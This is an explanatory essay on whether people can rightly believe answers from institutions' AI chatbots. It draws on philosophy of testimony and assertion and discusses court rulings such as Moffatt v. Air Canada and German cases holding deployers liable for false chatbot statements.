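# Trust in official AI channels whose answers users cannot check

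## What it means to take an institution's word

An official AI channel is an AI system that an institution uses to answer the public in its own name. Airlines, tax agencies, city governments and courts have opened such channels, usually as a chat window on a website. The channel generally runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent replies to questions. Typically one company builds the model, and the institution that offers the system to the public is called the deployer. People ask these channels about refunds, permits, taxes and inheritances, and many act on the replies. Whether they are entitled to believe a reply they cannot check is a question for the philosophy of testimony, the study of how people come to know things from what others tell them.

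A man whose employer has cut his hours asks the national benefits agency's chat assistant whether he can now get help with his rent. It replies that he qualifies because his household income has fallen below the limit, and that he must claim within a month. He has no practical way to check this before he claims. The regulations are public, but they are long and full of cross-references, and he would not know if he had missed an exception. He could claim and wait for the decision, which would show whether the assistant was wrong, but by then he may have signed a new lease because of its answer. If the assistant had wrongly told him he did not qualify, the error could have stayed hidden for good, because people who think they do not qualify seldom apply and he would probably never have claimed.

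### Testimony, warrant and trust

Philosophers use "testimony" more broadly than lawyers do. They mean a source of belief that includes any case of one party telling another that something is so, from a friend's report of last night's score to a statement under oath. Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable enough to count as knowledge if it is true. If a man concludes that he qualifies for a payment because his horoscope said money was coming, his belief may be true, but it has no warrant. Warrant transfer occurs when a hearer accepts a claim from a source and thereby acquires the source's own warrant for it.

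The American philosopher Tyler Burge distinguishes two kinds of warrant: justification, which consists of reasons that a person has and could give, and entitlement, which a person can have without having or being able to state any reasons. In the standard example, a small child who sees a cup is entitled to believe that a cup is there, although the child could say nothing about the reliability of eyesight. Burge extends entitlement to memory, reasoning and the word of others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* warns against treating entitlement as a hidden form of evidence, because a believer never gains it through anything he does or recognizes.

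A defeater is information that removes or weakens the warrant for a belief, by counting against either the claim or its source. A letter from the agency giving a lower income limit would be evidence against the claim that the man qualifies. A news report that the assistant had been quoting last year's limits would be a reason to distrust the assistant, though it wouldn't show that this particular answer was wrong. In either case, he should stop believing that he qualifies until he has found out more.

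Trusting something takes more than relying on it. *Credible LLMs* (Löschke, 2025) gives the example of a climber who must get down a mountain before dark and has only one old rope. The climber relies on the rope because the plan depends on its holding, but may doubt it all the way down. Trust also involves an expectation about how another party will treat the person who trusts. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) follows Annette Baier, who described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Katherine Hawley tied it to a commitment that the trusted person has taken on. A patient whose doctor misses a common disease has a grievance against the doctor, while a driver whose speedometer fails has no grievance against the speedometer.

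On this view a chat assistant is an instrument like the speedometer, and Álvarez and Espinosa classify it that way. Some writers use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine output that resembles testimony even though nobody can hold the machine morally or socially accountable. Álvarez and Espinosa reject that label too as theoretically inadequate, though they grant that in practice audiences take the output as testimony. Löschke thinks that mere reliance leaves something out. People now use language models as advisers, and advice gives them a reason to act, whereas a rope gives nobody a reason to climb down. He would judge the models by their credibility, as one judges an expert consulted on a single matter, and leave aside whether they care about the person asking.

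When the man uses an official channel, he can rely on the assistant as a device and also trust the agency that put it there, since an agency can make commitments and answer for breaking them. However well the assistant works, his trust in the agency extends to the assistant's answers only if they count as the agency's own statements.

### Whether the hearer needs reasons of his own

Hardly anyone denies that people gain knowledge from testimony. Philosophers mostly argue about how and when they gain it (Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). Reductionists, who look back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the source reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Warrant from testimony then reduces to perception, memory and inference. The hearer hears the claim, remembers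 that such sources have usually been right, and infers that this one probably is too. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell him unless he has a reason to doubt it (a defeater).

In 1992, C. A. J. Coady raised two of the main objections to the most general form of reductionism, which holds that a hearer has reason to believe a report because testimony as a whole tends to be true. The first is that the evidence is circular. Someone who checks Alice's report against Bill's needs a reason to believe Bill, and if that reason is Carly's word, he must either find a fourth witness or go back to Alice. The second is that he cannot solve this by checking the facts himself, because nobody has time to confirm more than a small part of what they have learned about history or medicine. The man with the rent question has the same problem if he relies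 on the general accuracy of official statements, because nearly everything he knows about their accuracy came from newspapers, neighbours and officials.

Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that nobody can justify trusting testimony in general, but thinks nobody needs to. On her view, a hearer needs grounds to believe that a particular speaker is trustworthy about a particular claim on a particular occasion. A trustworthy speaker must be both sincere and competent. Competence here means that if the speaker sincerely asserted the claim, it would be true. Fricker says a general right to believe speakers without assessing them would be "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

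Fricker demands an assessment that hearers mostly carry out without noticing, by staying alert to a speaker's tone and manner. She lets them start by presuming that the speaker is sincere, but they may presume competence only on topics that people nearly always get right, such as their own names, where they work and what they had for breakfast. On other topics, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances. Entitlement to a rent subsidy is clearly one of these other topics, so by Fricker's standard the man should not believe the assistant until he knows something about how good it is at benefit law.

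Her critics give the example of a traveller in a foreign city who asks a passer-by for directions to his hotel. He knows almost nothing about the passer-by, yet he seems perfectly reasonable in believing that the hotel is three blocks down the road. This is a good argument against a strict demand for reasons. It gives less support to the trust of the man at the screen, because he can't check his answer, whereas the traveller will discover any mistake after a short walk.

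How much monitoring achieves is also in doubt. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, draws on the psychology of deception detection to argue that hearers who watch speakers for signs of untrustworthiness do about as well as hearers who trust blindly. If he is right, the man loses little by dealing with a screen that has no face or tone of voice. Sincerity may hardly matter anyway. Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a machine cannot be insincere, since a mismatch between its internal state and its output is only a breakdown. Williams had much simpler machines in view, but if the point carries over, the man's question about the assistant is almost entirely about its competence, which he cannot judge from its manner.

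Burge gave non-reductionism its best-known formulation, the Acceptance Principle, in his 1993 paper "Content Preservation". As Graham (2016) words it in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, a person is entitled to accept a proposition that he or she understands and that is presented as true, "unless there are stronger reasons not to". Burge argued that an intelligible assertion is, on its face, a sign of a rational source, because only a being that has beliefs and intentions and works with reasons could produce one. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) identifies two default entitlements in this account, one to rely on one's own understanding of the words and one to rely on the rationality of their source. Burge held that reflection on the nature of reason was enough to establish the principle. Graham grants the principle for the sake of argument but finds the case for that foundation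 inadequate. He thinks the principle may be true only because of contingent facts about human social life.

That disagreement matters a good deal once machines can write, because the man can understand the assistant's reply without knowing whether it expresses the reasons of any rational being. In 2008, Jennifer Lackey described a similar case without a machine. Someone sees a group of aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, in which they seem to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to believe or doubt the story. Critics of non-reductionism conclude that believing it would be irrational, and therefore that a report's being intelligible and unchallenged is not enough to justify believing it.

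Even where the Acceptance Principle applies, being entitled to believe what one is told does not guarantee that the belief is true. As Graham reconstructs Burge's wider theory, the entitlement requires that the hearer's capacity to understand and accept speech be working normally and be reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which the human language faculty emerged and in which people learn to talk. The hearer's present conditions need not be normal, so someone who is unknowingly among habitual liars is still entitled to believe them. A non-reductionist could therefore find the man intellectually blameless even though his belief is false and he has a lease he cannot afford.

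Lackey's proposal takes something from each side. The hearer needs enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, which is less than reductionists require, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This seems the most useful position for official channels because it separates the user's responsibility from the deployer's. The man can look for signs that the assistant is sensible to consult, but only the deployer can make it reliable, and his care cannot make up for the deployer's failure to do so.

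### Reasons held at second hand

Experts have much of the knowledge the man would need. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asked how anyone can rationally believe something on an expert's word. Hardwig begins with his own beliefs that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a particular kind of extra contraction. He has evidence for none of them. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but he lacks the time to do so for all, and for some he also lacks the ability. Epistemic dependence means relying on reasons that other people have but that one does not have and often could not assess.

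His argument concerns an expert, A, a layman, B, and a proposition, p.

1. A has evidence that p is true, and B has none.
2. B has good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry that would produce such evidence.
3. B therefore has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for believing p.
4. B's own belief that p is therefore rational, although B still has no evidence for p.

The last step is the contentious one, and Hardwig admits that it introduces "a very odd kind of good reason". B has evidence that A knows what he is talking about, but hearing of A's inquiry does not strengthen the case for p itself. A chain of such appeals must therefore end with somebody who has the evidence for p.

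He accepts the oddity because the alternative looks worse. If B's belief were irrational whenever B could not conduct the inquiry, judge its merits or even understand it, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. The argument also applies to everyday matters. A driver who takes a service station attendant's word that the oil is fine is in B's position, though nobody would call the attendant an expert.

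One objection is that this is blind faith, because if B cannot follow A's reasons, B is badly placed to tell whether A is an expert at all. Hardwig agrees that a layman's questions will catch only the more obvious quacks, and he describes rational deference as sometimes "passively and uncritically accepting what we are given to believe". Part of his answer is that a person who insisted on thinking for himself about everything would do worse. He would end up with crude and untested beliefs, because he would be relying on his own casual inquiry instead of an expert's sustained one.

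Hardwig also sets conditions on deference. B must have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, because merely believing so does not support B's own belief. B can improve his position by consulting other experts, as when a patient asks several doctors about a cardiologist, but he still depends on experts, now through a longer chain. If B has no way of finding out who the experts are, he cannot rationally defer. If the experts disagree and he cannot rank them, he should suspend belief where he can. He may also refuse to defer to an expert he suspects of having a stake in the outcome, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions count for more with laymen because, unlike the expert's peers, they cannot test the argument on its merits. Hardwig grants that B may do all of this properly and still be wrong.

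Some philosophers think the layman's position is better than it has been made to sound. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, counts Jonathan Adler, Fricker and Alvin Goldman among them. These philosophers argue that hearers normally have plenty of indirect evidence: several sources confirm the same report, hearers can partly check the speaker's honesty and competence, and experts build up a record of successful predictions. Boaz Miller replied in 2015 with cases from science. A researcher may believe one colleague whose data are sound and another whose data are defective, with exactly the same evidence about the trustworthiness of each. Only the first belief is knowledge, so the difference must lie in the colleague's evidence, outside the believer's mind.

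Both camps would give the man with the rent question much the same advice, which is to look for reasons to think that someone behind the answer has done the work needed to get it right. Miller's argument also implies that two people could ask the same assistant similar questions and one could get a correct statement of the rules while the other got a plausible invention, with nothing on either screen to show which was which.

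### What supports belief in a human official

An institution can vouch for something that no single member knows. Hardwig discusses a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the group arrived at a given number in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which members of the United Nations Population Commission divided up the research for a report. Before the report came out, none of them believed, or had the evidence for, its combined claim about population trends across the Americas, yet the commission seems to have testified to it. A benefits agency divides knowledge in a somewhat similar way among lawyers who know the regulations, programmers who know the payment system and caseworkers who know the claimants.

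At the counter, though, the man meets one clerk. He cannot check her answer any more than he can check the assistant's, but he ordinarily has decent grounds for believing it. The agency has trained her in the rules, and she can open his file to answer for his household rather than for households in general. Her competence depends on both, since a clerk may know the law thoroughly and still have the wrong man's payslips in front of her. A supervisor reviews at least some of her work, so a second person can recognize a mistake. The man can also ask her why he qualifies and judge whether her explanation is coherent. Scientists do the same with collaborators from other fields, according to fieldwork by Susann Wagenknecht that Miller and Freiman review.

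Her name and the complaints procedure give her a reason to be careful, and they give him recourse if she was not. Paul Faulkner's theory of trust, as Álvarez and Espinosa present it, emphasizes that a speaker who knows somebody depends on her word has a reason to be honest and stands to lose her reputation if she is not.

None of this is proof. The man has not inspected the training manual or met the supervisor. His rough picture of how offices work came mostly from other people, which ought to trouble a strict reductionist. Outward signs such as a clerk's badge are evidence, but of uncertain strength. Miller and Freiman report Gloria Origgi's point that nobody can be sure how closely marks of standing, such as a prestigious affiliation, track reliability. They also report Hardwig's 1991 observation that institutional penalties for scientific fraud are often missing or ineffective. Public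 offices may do better or worse than laboratories in this respect.

The man's picture of a clerk is no longer informative when a language model does the clerk's job. Training a model means adjusting a program until it predicts text well, which doesn't ensure that it has mastered this agency's rules. The assistant may lack access to the man's file, and its answers may go unreviewed. It will explain an answer on request, but the same process produces both the answer and the explanation, so a good explanation is only weak evidence that the answer is right. A deployer can restore most of these reasons for trust by testing the system, connecting it to records and having staff read the transcripts, but the man can't tell from his experience with clerks whether it has done so.

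### Four things a user may be unable to check

"He cannot check the answer" can mean four different things, and they call for different remedies.

A claimant may be unable to check whether the answer about his eligibility is true. To do so, he would need the rules, the facts of his household and the skill to apply the rules to those facts. In the terms of Hardwig's argument, this is evidence about p, where p is the answer he was given. An ordinary claimant asks because he lacks that evidence.

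The source's competence is how often the assistant answers questions of this kind correctly. An examiner could measure it without looking at the man's case, by asking the assistant several hundred benefit questions with known answers and counting the errors. The man has no such count unless the agency publishes one. His own experience is a poor substitute, because even a bad system is right some of the time and he learns the outcome of very few answers. A competent assistant can also be wrong in any single case. If it answers 95 out of 100 people correctly, the five who get wrong answers have as much reason to be confident in them as the others have in theirs.

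An assistant's answers also depend on how the agency has configured it, including which model is running, what standing instructions it has, which documents it can draw on and how old they are, and whether it can see personal records. Two agencies using the same model could give opposite answers because one had loaded last year's rates. Users see none of these settings and may not see when they change. A change can invalidate what they or anyone else had learned about the system's competence, because a test result describes only the configuration that was tested. A clerk might also give different answers on different days, but could usually explain what had changed.

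Finally, he may not know whether the institution stands behind the answer. The agency might honour it, or at least remedy any harm if it is false. Or it might treat the answer as general information for which it takes no responsibility, perhaps pointing to a disclaimer. Some philosophers would put this question first. On the assurance view, telling someone something means taking responsibility to them for its truth, and this assurance helps to justify the hearer's belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case from Lackey against this view, in which Evelyn eavesdrops on a friend's remark to someone else. She has received no assurance, but she knows as much about the speaker as the intended hearer does, and her belief seems equally well justified.

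If the eavesdropper case succeeds, the agency's backing determines what the man can ask for if the answer he received is false, but does not by itself make that answer more likely to be true. The backing may still make later answers more accurate, because an agency that has to make up for its assistant's mistakes has a reason to look for them.

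## Air Canada's chatbot and the question of who is speaking

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, customers who had to travel immediately or had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38.

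The answer was wrong. It linked to a page headed "Bereavement travel", whose policy excluded applications made after the trip. Moffatt applied on 17 November and wrote to the airline repeatedly over the winter. In February an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

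Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* describes it as Canada's first online quasi-judicial tribunal, which handles certain claims worth up to C$5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt, who had no lawyer, had not used the term. To succeed, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading representation. The claimant must also have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result.

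Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. Air Canada's representative had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what sort of chatbot it used, and Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare without the chatbot's false answer, so that answer had caused the loss.

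Air Canada's main defence was that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Some later accounts, including *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), say the airline itself called the chatbot a "separate legal entity", but those were Rivers's words for what the argument implied. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for the whole site. The airline's actual argument was broader, since it would also have excused a false statement by a clerk on the telephone.

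Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. Rivers nevertheless found his reliance on the chatbot reasonable, because Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy" than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Reading the page would have defeated Moffatt's belief that the refund was available, and some philosophers hold that evidence a person ought to have looked at can defeat a belief even if he never saw it. Rivers in effect decided that this page was not such evidence. That is a little generous, since the page was one click away, but a chatbot is no use to customers if they must read the policy before believing its answers. Rivers also relied on Air Canada's failure to explain, so a company that told its chatbot's users which page prevails might do better.

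He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because two of the sums in the decision are each off by C$10.

The ruling settled who had to pay, but not who, if anyone, had told Moffatt that the refund was available. Moffatt had the airline's word if the airline did, but only the output of a device on its website if nobody did. Rivers's comparison with a static page does not answer this question, because an employee normally writes or approves the sentences on a static page. An employee may have written the chatbot's sentence too, since Moffatt's conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots gave replies that staff had written in advance. In that case the airline asserted the false rule as plainly as if it had printed it in a leaflet. The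 question is harder when a language model composes a sentence for one customer and no employee has seen it, as is now common.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Asserting something means presenting it as true in a way that makes the speaker answerable for it. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller think that machines can do something close to this. They ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since it serves the same purpose and passengers learn their gate number from it in the same way.

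*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets out two requirements that a chatbot must meet for its outputs to count as assertions. First, the outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are meant to be true or informative. A model trained only to predict text fails this test, because its outputs are meant to be likely continuations. A model may pass if its developers have trained it further to give correct answers, or answers that stay close to source documents. Second, the chatbot must be open to sanction by those it deals with, because assertion is a social practice with rules.

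*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) explains that sanction, in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, requires hearers to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to their doing so, and a loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since developers adjust models in response to people's ratings. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer with a button for reporting bad readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. The complaints don't harm the thermometer, because it has no interests. The same seems true of Air Canada's chatbot. Moffatt's complaint gave the airline a reason to correct the chatbot, but only the airline lost money.

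Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion by considering what people owe each other in conversation. In the clearest cases of assertion, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the hearer. Cooperation requires "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's purpose in the conversation its proper weight and to act accordingly. Between partners in a joint undertaking, such respect creates a duty to return it, because taking the benefit without giving anything back is free riding. Someone who walks off while another person is mid-sentence owes them an explanation or an apology, but someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still writing owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no such respect for the user, so it was not cooperating and cannot assert.

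What people owe a chatbot is a doubtful guide to what it can do. Almotahari accepts that adults can show discursive respect to very young children, who owe them none in return, and explains this by the adult's role as a caretaker. A service built to attend to customers might be another exception. Almotahari also uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for one direct way of passing on knowledge, and allows that chatbots may pass it on in some other way, perhaps as a reliable clock does. On this view, Moffatt could have learned something from a good chatbot, but not by taking its word.

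Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots defend their claims when users challenge them, give reasons, and often withdraw a claim that turns out to be unsupported. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinated" also assume that it was presenting something as fact, since they worry much less about falsehoods in a story they asked it to make up. But the objections are weighty too. To assert something, a speaker arguably needs to understand the words, be capable of belief and intention, keep track of what the hearer thinks, and be subject to the rules of assertion.

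Williams and Bayne respond to this dilemma by comparing the chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She is not yet a full participant in the practice of assertion, but is becoming one. They call this "proto-assertion" and think that chatbots do something similar, because the capacities in dispute come in degrees. On belief, for example, they cite experiments by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns inside two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Altering those patterns could make the models treat false statements as true.

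"Partial asserter" is a sensible description of the chatbot, and it may become more apt as models improve. It is less useful to a passenger claiming a refund, because being a partial asserter doesn't make the chatbot partly liable for the C$812.02. If an airline put a toddler at its information desk, customers would hold the airline responsible for the toddler's answers.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) draws on theories that words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate or follow the conventions of a language. Mallory argues that chatbots do neither, so their outputs are literally meaningless. On this view, users who treat the outputs as meaningful are not deluded but playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, yet she asked him to leave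 the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum feared she was deluded, but Mallory thinks she was imagining, much as a child imagines that a doll is a baby. Make-believe can also teach people about the world. For example, someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by briefly pretending that Italy is a boot.

Williams and Bayne object that on Mallory's view, advanced chatbots differ from calculators only in how well they support the game. Moffatt's case raises another difficulty, because a promise made inside a game creates no debt outside it. Mallory could reply that a company that hands out a misleading map is at fault even though the map asserts nothing. That would support Rivers's award, but it would still mean that nobody had assured Moffatt of a refund.

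### Speaking through a proxy

These theories disagree about the chatbot, but none of them makes it answerable for a refund, so the passenger has to seek one from the airline. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue more generally in *The Testimony Gap* that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. This rule seems too strict, since a reliable source can support a belief without giving anyone an assurance, as Lackey's eavesdropper case suggests. But it does point to something an institution can add to a device, a party that answers for what the device tells people.

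A proxy assertion is an assertion by one party that counts as another's. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* opens with a 2017 statement by Kevin Lewis, a spokesman for Barack Obama, denying that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of any US citizen. The denial counted as Obama's, so Obama would have been the liar if he had known it to be false. Lewis did not even have to believe it. Ludwig compares the spokesperson's role to that of a rook in chess. Players accept a piece of wood as a rook, and its moves then count in the game. Similarly, a spokesperson's words commit her principal, the person or body she speaks for, because the principal has authorized her and the audience understands the practice and knows she has the role.

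A group can even commit itself to something that all its members reject. Ludwig describes a chess club that has agreed to meet in the library if the place is central, the time is convenient and the facilities are adequate. The members vote on each condition separately, and each wins a two-thirds majority, although every member thinks one of the three fails. The club can still sincerely announce that the library meets all three conditions, because the members are jointly committed to acting on the announcement. So Air Canada could have asserted the refund rule even if nobody there believed it. The airline was also not prepared to act on the rule, but that would make the assertion defective, and it would still be an assertion, just as a person's insincere assertion is.

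Several philosophers have extended the idea to machines. Philip Nickel models this on a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She does the talking, and he is responsible for what she asks for. Arora, whose 2024 account Williams and Bayne discuss, argues that some machine utterances are proxy assertions, made on behalf of the people or firms that design or deploy the machine. This account is attractive because the machine needs no beliefs, intentions or interests of its own. For the same reason, it also covers talking clocks and thermometers, and Williams and Bayne object that it leaves out how much more a chatbot does.

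They also doubt that most chatbot conversations have a principal. When someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about the causes of a war, it is hard to say who is speaking through it. They accept that a police department is a better candidate when it uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and has endorsed the outputs in advance, an example from Green and Michel, but they think this makes the theory too narrow to be of much interest. The theory is still wide enough to cover official AI channels such as Air Canada's chatbot, where the airline's name is on the page and the customer is asking about the airline's own fares.

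Butlin and Viebahn raise a more troublesome objection, which Williams and Bayne endorse. A proxy who reads out a script only conveys somebody else's assertion, but a proxy who chooses what to say makes her own assertions about what her principal thinks. To do that, she needs all the capacities that chatbots may lack. A chatbot that composes its own sentences looks more like the second kind of proxy, since no employee has written a script for it.

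### A sentence that nobody approved

Under Ludwig's rules about disavowal, Air Canada had a better argument than the one it used. A principal may disavow whatever a spokesperson says beyond the spokesperson's authority. If the spokesperson has a set text, the principal may disavow anything that departs from it. If she may choose her own words, the principal is responsible for the gist but not the details, and may disavow a statement that clearly contradicts what she was supposed to convey. When the White House press secretary Sean Spicer remarked in April 2017 that Hitler had not used chemical weapons, few people thought the remark committed the Trump administration to anything. Air Canada could have argued that its policy was on the linked page, that the chatbot's answer contradicted the policy, and that nobody had approved the answer.

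A person's role can give them authority to speak for an organization, even if the organization has not approved each sentence. In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) gives examples of acting through others, including a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson and a company that files for bankruptcy through a law firm. The foreperson has authority to announce one particular decision, and if she misreads it, the other jurors can correct her. The lawyers have authority to act for the company in a range of matters, and the company normally cannot escape a filing by showing that no director had approved the wording. In a note, Ludwig allows that a principal can give someone the power to commit it, as with a general power of attorney, and that she may then assert things on its behalf that it never intended.

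Customer-service staff have some of this power. When a clerk misstates the refund policy, the customer can reasonably say that Air Canada told him so, even if no manager approved her statement and her training manual had the right rule. The law of agency has a similar doctrine, apparent authority, under which an agent can bind a principal that has led outsiders to think she has the power to do so. A customer can see that the airline has put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about fares, but not the limits the airline has privately set for it. Airlines lack the privilege that sometimes lets a tax office disregard what its staff tell people. Air Canada also disavowed the chatbot's answer too late to help Moffatt, who had taken both flights by February.

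Ludwig's account is still difficult to apply to software, because for him a spokesperson must act intentionally in the role, and perhaps a chatbot cannot act intentionally at all. But in his theory, things can have statuses as well as people. A $20 bill counts as money because a community accepts it as money, and the bill does not have to intend anything. A chatbot's answers could likewise count as the airline's statements because the airline presents them as its answers and the public accepts them as such. This also avoids Butlin and Viebahn's choice between the reader and the interpreter, since the chatbot would be neither, and the airline would be asserting through a practice it had set up.

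Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2017) helps determine when an institution has spoken in this way. On her account, a group asserts something through a spokesperson when the spokesperson has the authority to convey information on the subject, intends to convey the claim, and is acting as the group's representative. The group does not have to approve the particular sentence. A false statement about bereavement refunds falls within the domain of an airline's customer-service channel, but a forecast of the airline's share price would not.

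Lackey's requirement of intention fits a clerk better than a chatbot. Her account can apply to official channels only if the intention is the deployer's, since the deployer intends the channel's answers on certain subjects to inform the public of its policies. This amends her view only modestly, because the deployer chose both the subjects and the audience.

Ludwig says that someone is a spokesperson only if people collectively accept her in the role. Lackey objects that a police department's spokeswoman would still be its spokeswoman if sexist officers and a sexist public refused to treat her as one. Ludwig answers that the acceptance that counts comes from the wider community, whose legal system lets the police chief appoint her. On either view, an institution's private opinion of its chatbot matters little. Even if everyone at Air Canada had thought the chatbot unreliable, it would still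 have been the airline's channel for questions about fares.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that a company can be responsible for everything its chatbot tells people. Löhr imagines a home assistant sold on the understanding that it will make mistakes while it learns its owner's habits. If it fails to turn on the oven, the owner has no complaint against the maker, because the maker neither controlled the error nor could have predicted it. The assistant does not seem able to owe anyone anything either, so nobody is responsible. This example depends on the owner having agreed to put up with mistakes. Löhr accepts that someone who orders chocolate through the same kind of assistant is dealing with the company, which owes an apology if socks arrive. Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's own refunds, which is much more like ordering the chocolate.

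The best account of the case is that Air Canada asserted the false refund rule, even if no employee had ever seen the sentence. Whether an institution may properly assert something that nobody in it has checked is a separate question. The assertion gave Moffatt the airline's commitment, but not the benefit of its knowledge. A person's sincere assertion normally draws on what that person believes, whereas Air Canada asserted the false rule on the same day that its own website stated the correct one.

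### Later rulings on the deployer's responsibility

The ruling behind Schneier and Sanders's essay came from Munich. In January 2026, a search for the name of a German publishing business and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google's language model writes to accompany the ordinary results. The overview linked the business to subscription traps and to bills based on phone calls that never took place. Google did not dispute that its autocomplete had suggested the search. The publishers told the court that the material was about other companies they had no connection with. In LG München I (2026), a judgment of 28 May, Munich's Regional Court I granted an interim injunction against most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

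Google argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically, without adopting it as its own, and so became responsible only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that the overviews were Google's own content, so Google lost the protection European law gives companies that host other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarizes the reasons: the overviews are in their own words, they contain claims found in none of the sources, and treating them as search results would leave the victims with no legal remedy. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

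The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that users should check the overviews themselves. Rivers took a similar view of the linked page, but Moffatt had relied on a false answer, whereas the publishers were the subject of one. Google was also answering questions about other people's business, on which nobody supposes it has authority. The judgment shows that a court will treat generated text as the operator's own, but it does not show that readers are right to believe that text. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google said it would appeal.

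Schneier and Sanders would apply the principle generally. They argue that an AI agent is an agent of whoever deploys it and that the law should treat it as one. A company is liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers, they note, and would have a reason to replace those writers with software if doing so removed the liability. They accept that holding companies liable for AI may make some services unprofitable. Their strongest point is that a company free to honour its chatbot's statements when they suited it and disavow them when they did not would keep the benefit of speaking to customers and leave those customers with the risk.

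A German case about a cosmetic-treatment company, Aesthetify, is closer to Moffatt's. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbot on the company's website presented its two managing doctors as specialists in aesthetic surgery or aesthetic medicine. Neither had completed specialist training. The company replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that an outside firm had trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such claim. If so, nobody had written or approved what the chatbot said about the doctors.

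The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still held the company responsible. It treated the chatbot as a technical means by which the company communicated with patients. It inferred that the company had enough control because the false answers stopped after the company responded to the complaint by having an instruction and a keyword filter added. This only partly weakens Löhr's claim that nobody controls what such systems produce, because a filter for one word does not prevent other mistakes. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the decision as not yet final, with permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

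DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, under which a company is liable for its chatbot's false statements however careful it was. The Canadian case supports this only in part. Rivers required negligence, but he found it without any evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, so a company that offers no evidence of its precautions may fare no better than under strict liability. DLA Piper notes that neither case reached a high-level court, and as of June 2026 it knew of no similar decision in the United States.

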